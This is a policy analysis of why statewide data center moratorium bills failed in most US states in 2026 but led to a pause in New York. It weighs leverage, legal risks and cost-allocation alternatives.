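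**Opposition from industry and unions.** Business groups and construction unions fought Maryland's bill hard. *Unions, industry halted new regulations on data centers*, published by the radio station KLFD, attributes the failure of regulations in Minnesota to similar opposition. But New York's Act passed despite objections from business and a union group, and Oklahoma's bill died without any testimony against it.

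Opponents also use many of the same arguments against ordinary regulation. In Colorado, the industry said proposed energy and water rules were strict enough to scare away development, and the bill failed, according to Axios' *Colorado lawmakers kill bid to regulate data center industry* (2026). A competing incentives bill had failed days earlier. Industry opposition therefore helps explain why legislators do little about data centers, but not why they would reject a pause in particular.

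**Fear of losing investment** may help explain why the bills stalled in Georgia and Virginia, which had the most to lose, and in Oklahoma, whose governor wanted to make the state a center of the industry. It doesn't explain why Vermont's bill stalled, because officials there knew of no large project to lose. In May, Taxpayers Protection Alliance's *State Bill of Shame* (2026) warned that the longer pause proposed in New York would "effectively kill" data center construction and put the state at a competitive disadvantage. New York legislators shortened the pause but still passed it.

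**Some states preferred rules about cost.** Maryland and Oklahoma enacted rules on who pays for the grid, and Vermont's legislature passed some that the governor vetoed. Oklahoma's cost bill had 23 Republican and 13 Democratic sponsors, according to LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026), compared with two Republicans for the moratorium. Virginia chose site studies and a tax on data centers' electricity. NCEL's *Virginia leads the way on energy affordability in 2026* (2026) describes further measures the state chose, on reusing data centers' waste heat and on a voluntary program for large users to reduce peak demand.

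By May, some opponents of data centers had come to the same view. They were turning to narrower rules as statewide pauses failed, according to *US data center critics pivot from moratoria to regulations* (Weinschenk, 2026), an analysis for the Uptime Institute, an industry advisory group.

Georgia is the exception, because its cost bills died along with its moratoriums. The sponsors' minority status better explains the outcome there. Together, the two explanations account for all five states reasonably well. Fear of losing investment probably made legislators prefer milder measures, but that fear was also present in New York, where a pause passed.

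### What New York had

In New York, legislative leaders wanted a bill. Roy (2026) reports in *Legislature moves ahead on plan to slow data centers* that, after hearing from local governments and residents, the Democrats who lead the Assembly said the state had to step in. Opponents in other states had objected that a statewide pause takes power from local governments, but New York's leaders could present their pause as help for towns that felt outmatched.

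The sponsors were also experienced, but that can't be the main reason, because the bills had the same sponsors in March, when they weren't moving. Anna Kelles had already won the 2022 cryptocurrency moratorium, and MultiState describes Liz Krueger as a respected legislative leader.

New York legislators' willingness to change the bill was probably more important. *New York lawmakers pass first-in-nation data center moratorium* (French, 2026) reports that they weakened the pause and combined it with protections for households. A vote for the cost rules was therefore also a vote for a pause, whereas legislators in other states who favored cost rules could pass those and drop the moratorium.

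The Act is still not in force. New York has a pause because Hochul, unlike the other five governors, was willing to order one and could do so through an agency she controls. Foley & Lardner reports that lawyers have compared this to 2024, when Hochul used executive action to change New York City's congestion pricing program.

Hochul's order also avoided the problem that led to Maine's veto, the lack of an exception for one project. It exempted applications that were already complete, which spared the most advanced projects without naming any.

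### The case for buying time

Supporters of a pause usually argue that the state isn't ready. Krueger said that "massive data centers are gunning for New York" and that the state was unprepared, according to W.Media's *New York lawmakers propose temporary moratorium on data centers*. Ruwa Romman, who sponsored Georgia's shorter pause, told The Atlanta Voice that officials needed time to write rules "before we permanently alter the landscape of our state".

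As in Georgia, this argument is stronger for land than for electricity rates, because a legislature can correct rates the next year, at least for customers' future bills.

AI Now Institute's *Enact a Statewide or Regional Moratorium on Data Center Development* argues for pausing statewide rather than town by town, because a local pause can push a project into a neighboring area with weaker protections, and a new data center can raise electricity bills across a whole region. A statewide pause would also give the utility commission time to write rules for the whole state.

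Critics answer that legislators may not use the time. A Cardinal News commentary warns that a pause can become "the whole plan". Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026) argues that pauses can calm residents for a while but work only if officials also collect data, require more openness and bring companies and communities together. It accepts that a pause might give a town time to negotiate benefits or decide whether it wants a data center.

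Of the six states' original bills, only Vermont's and New York's both ordered a study and clearly left time to act on the findings.

### Does a pause give the state leverage?

A company that can't build until the state has written its rules has a reason to help finish them. In principle, a pause gives legislators leverage they lack while construction continues, but that leverage depends on what ends the pause.

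If a pause ends on a fixed date, a company that dislikes the proposed rules can oppose them and wait for the pause to end. The bills in Georgia, Oklahoma and Vermont had this weakness. New York's February bill avoided it by keeping approvals on hold until the rules were in place. Maryland's bill would have put even more pressure on developers, but only to accept gas or nuclear plants.

Hochul's order is somewhere in between. In *Data Center Moratorium Executive Order Response*, Kelles, the Assembly sponsor, welcomes that the pause will last until the state completes its review. Tying the pause to the review gives developers a reason to cooperate with it, but no reason to accept the Act's stricter rules.

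Leverage can also work against the state if the pause is open-ended, because legislators who want no data centers have a reason to delay the rules indefinitely. Developers would then have to decide whether to wait or build elsewhere.

### Objections from the right and the left

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, accepts that there are legitimate questions about resource use but calls moratoriums a "misguided policy sledgehammer". It objects to using an arbitrary limit to stop one kind of building when demand is growing. The two example projects partly support this objection, since New York's order stops a 50 MW data center but not a 49 MW one. Rules on cost also have thresholds, but a developer just above one can still build.

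*The Data Center Chessboard Has No Pause Button* (Depp, 2026) draws on Adam Smith's warning about officials who think they can move people around like chess pieces. The warning applies to a pause because developers will respond to one, perhaps by splitting projects, rushing to finish applications or crossing a state line.

On the left, Jacobin's *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution* (2026) calls blocking data centers a "tempting shortcut" and argues that the harder task is democratic oversight of how AI develops. It responds mainly to the federal bill from Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. This is a fair objection to a pause meant to change the course of AI, but it matters less for the state bills, most of which deal with power, water and land.

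### Have projects moved?

There is little evidence on whether a statewide pause would drive developers to other states. AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* describes a data center project that moved across the state line after meeting opposition in Memphis. That supports the idea that developers will relocate to avoid local resistance, but Tennessee had not imposed a statewide pause.

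New York is a better test, although its order is less than five months old. Hughes and Chayes (2026), in *Business groups say Hochul's pause on data centers could hurt New York*, report the industry's warnings from the day after the signing. Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026) puts the halted development at $10 billion, but those projects may resume when the pause ends.

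The $10 billion estimate is also small compared with the nearly 12 GW of data center requests in New York's interconnection queue. The project at the mill in Jay, Maine, would cost $550 million for 82 MW, and is probably cheaper per megawatt than most because it reuses an existing site. At that price, $10 billion would pay for about 1.5 GW, roughly an eighth of the queue. Either the estimate leaves out many projects, or most of the queue was not far enough along for the order to halt it.

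Moving a project within the same regional grid also doesn't remove its effect on electricity costs, as Maryland's ratepayer advocate warned. Campaigners see this as a reason for a wider pause. Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the US House Energy and Commerce Committee, has called for a national pause, according to Brookings.

### Have better rules followed?

Groton, Connecticut, adopted a one-year moratorium on data centers larger than 5,000 square feet and later banned those larger than 12,500 square feet, according to the AI Now Institute. The town used its pause to settle on a permanent rule, but whether a ban is a better rule depends on whether residents wanted the tax revenue.

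The utility AEP Ohio stopped agreeing to new data center connections until July 2025. That month, state regulators approved terms under which large new data centers must pay for most of the power they sign up for, even if they use less. This is close to what supporters of a pause hope for. But a utility with more requests than its lines can carry has a practical reason to pause, and that reason doesn't apply to every state.

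New York has begun similar work, which Governor Hochul could have ordered without pausing permits. According to DLA Piper, her order created a working group on grid connections and told regulators to consider a fund to protect other customers. Data centers might have to pay into the fund upfront and contribute to an insurance pool, which could cover the cost of equipment left unused if one of them closed.

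Other states, including Maryland and Oklahoma, have written such rules without pausing new data centers. New Jersey's governor signed three laws on electricity costs in early July 2026, a week before Hochul's order. One of the laws creates a separate process for setting data centers' rates, according to readMedia's *Governor Hochul* (2026), a press release that urged Hochul to follow New Jersey's example.

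States therefore don't need a moratorium to get better rules on electricity costs. A moratorium might still help with land use, because a rule that comes a year late can't protect a site that a developer has already cleared. The threat of a moratorium may also have made milder bills look reasonable in Maryland and Oklahoma, but legislators in Georgia faced the same threat and passed nothing.

### Could developers sue?

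No court appears to have ruled on a statewide data center pause. In Bloomberg Government's *States Move Cautiously to Rein in Booming Data Center Buildout*, lawyers said states "have quite a bit of authority to regulate" the delivery of electricity, though one also saw room for "significant litigation". An executive order may be easier to challenge than a law. For example, New York law sets deadlines for decisions on environmental permits, and a developer could argue that a governor cannot suspend those deadlines by executive order.

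Local governments are more exposed to legal challenges than states because they have only the powers their state gives them. A threat of legal action was enough to stop a pause in Hood County, Texas. In November, the developer TeraWulf took Lansing, New York, to court over records requests while a local data center ban was advancing, according to *Gonzalez renews data center bill push as Rochester discussion brings debate closer* (2026).

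The Southern Environmental Law Center and the Sierra Club have sued to challenge a permit that Georgia issued for four new fossil-fuel generating units, which they say Georgia Power wants to supply data centers. If they win, some of those data centers could be delayed even though Georgia never passed a moratorium.
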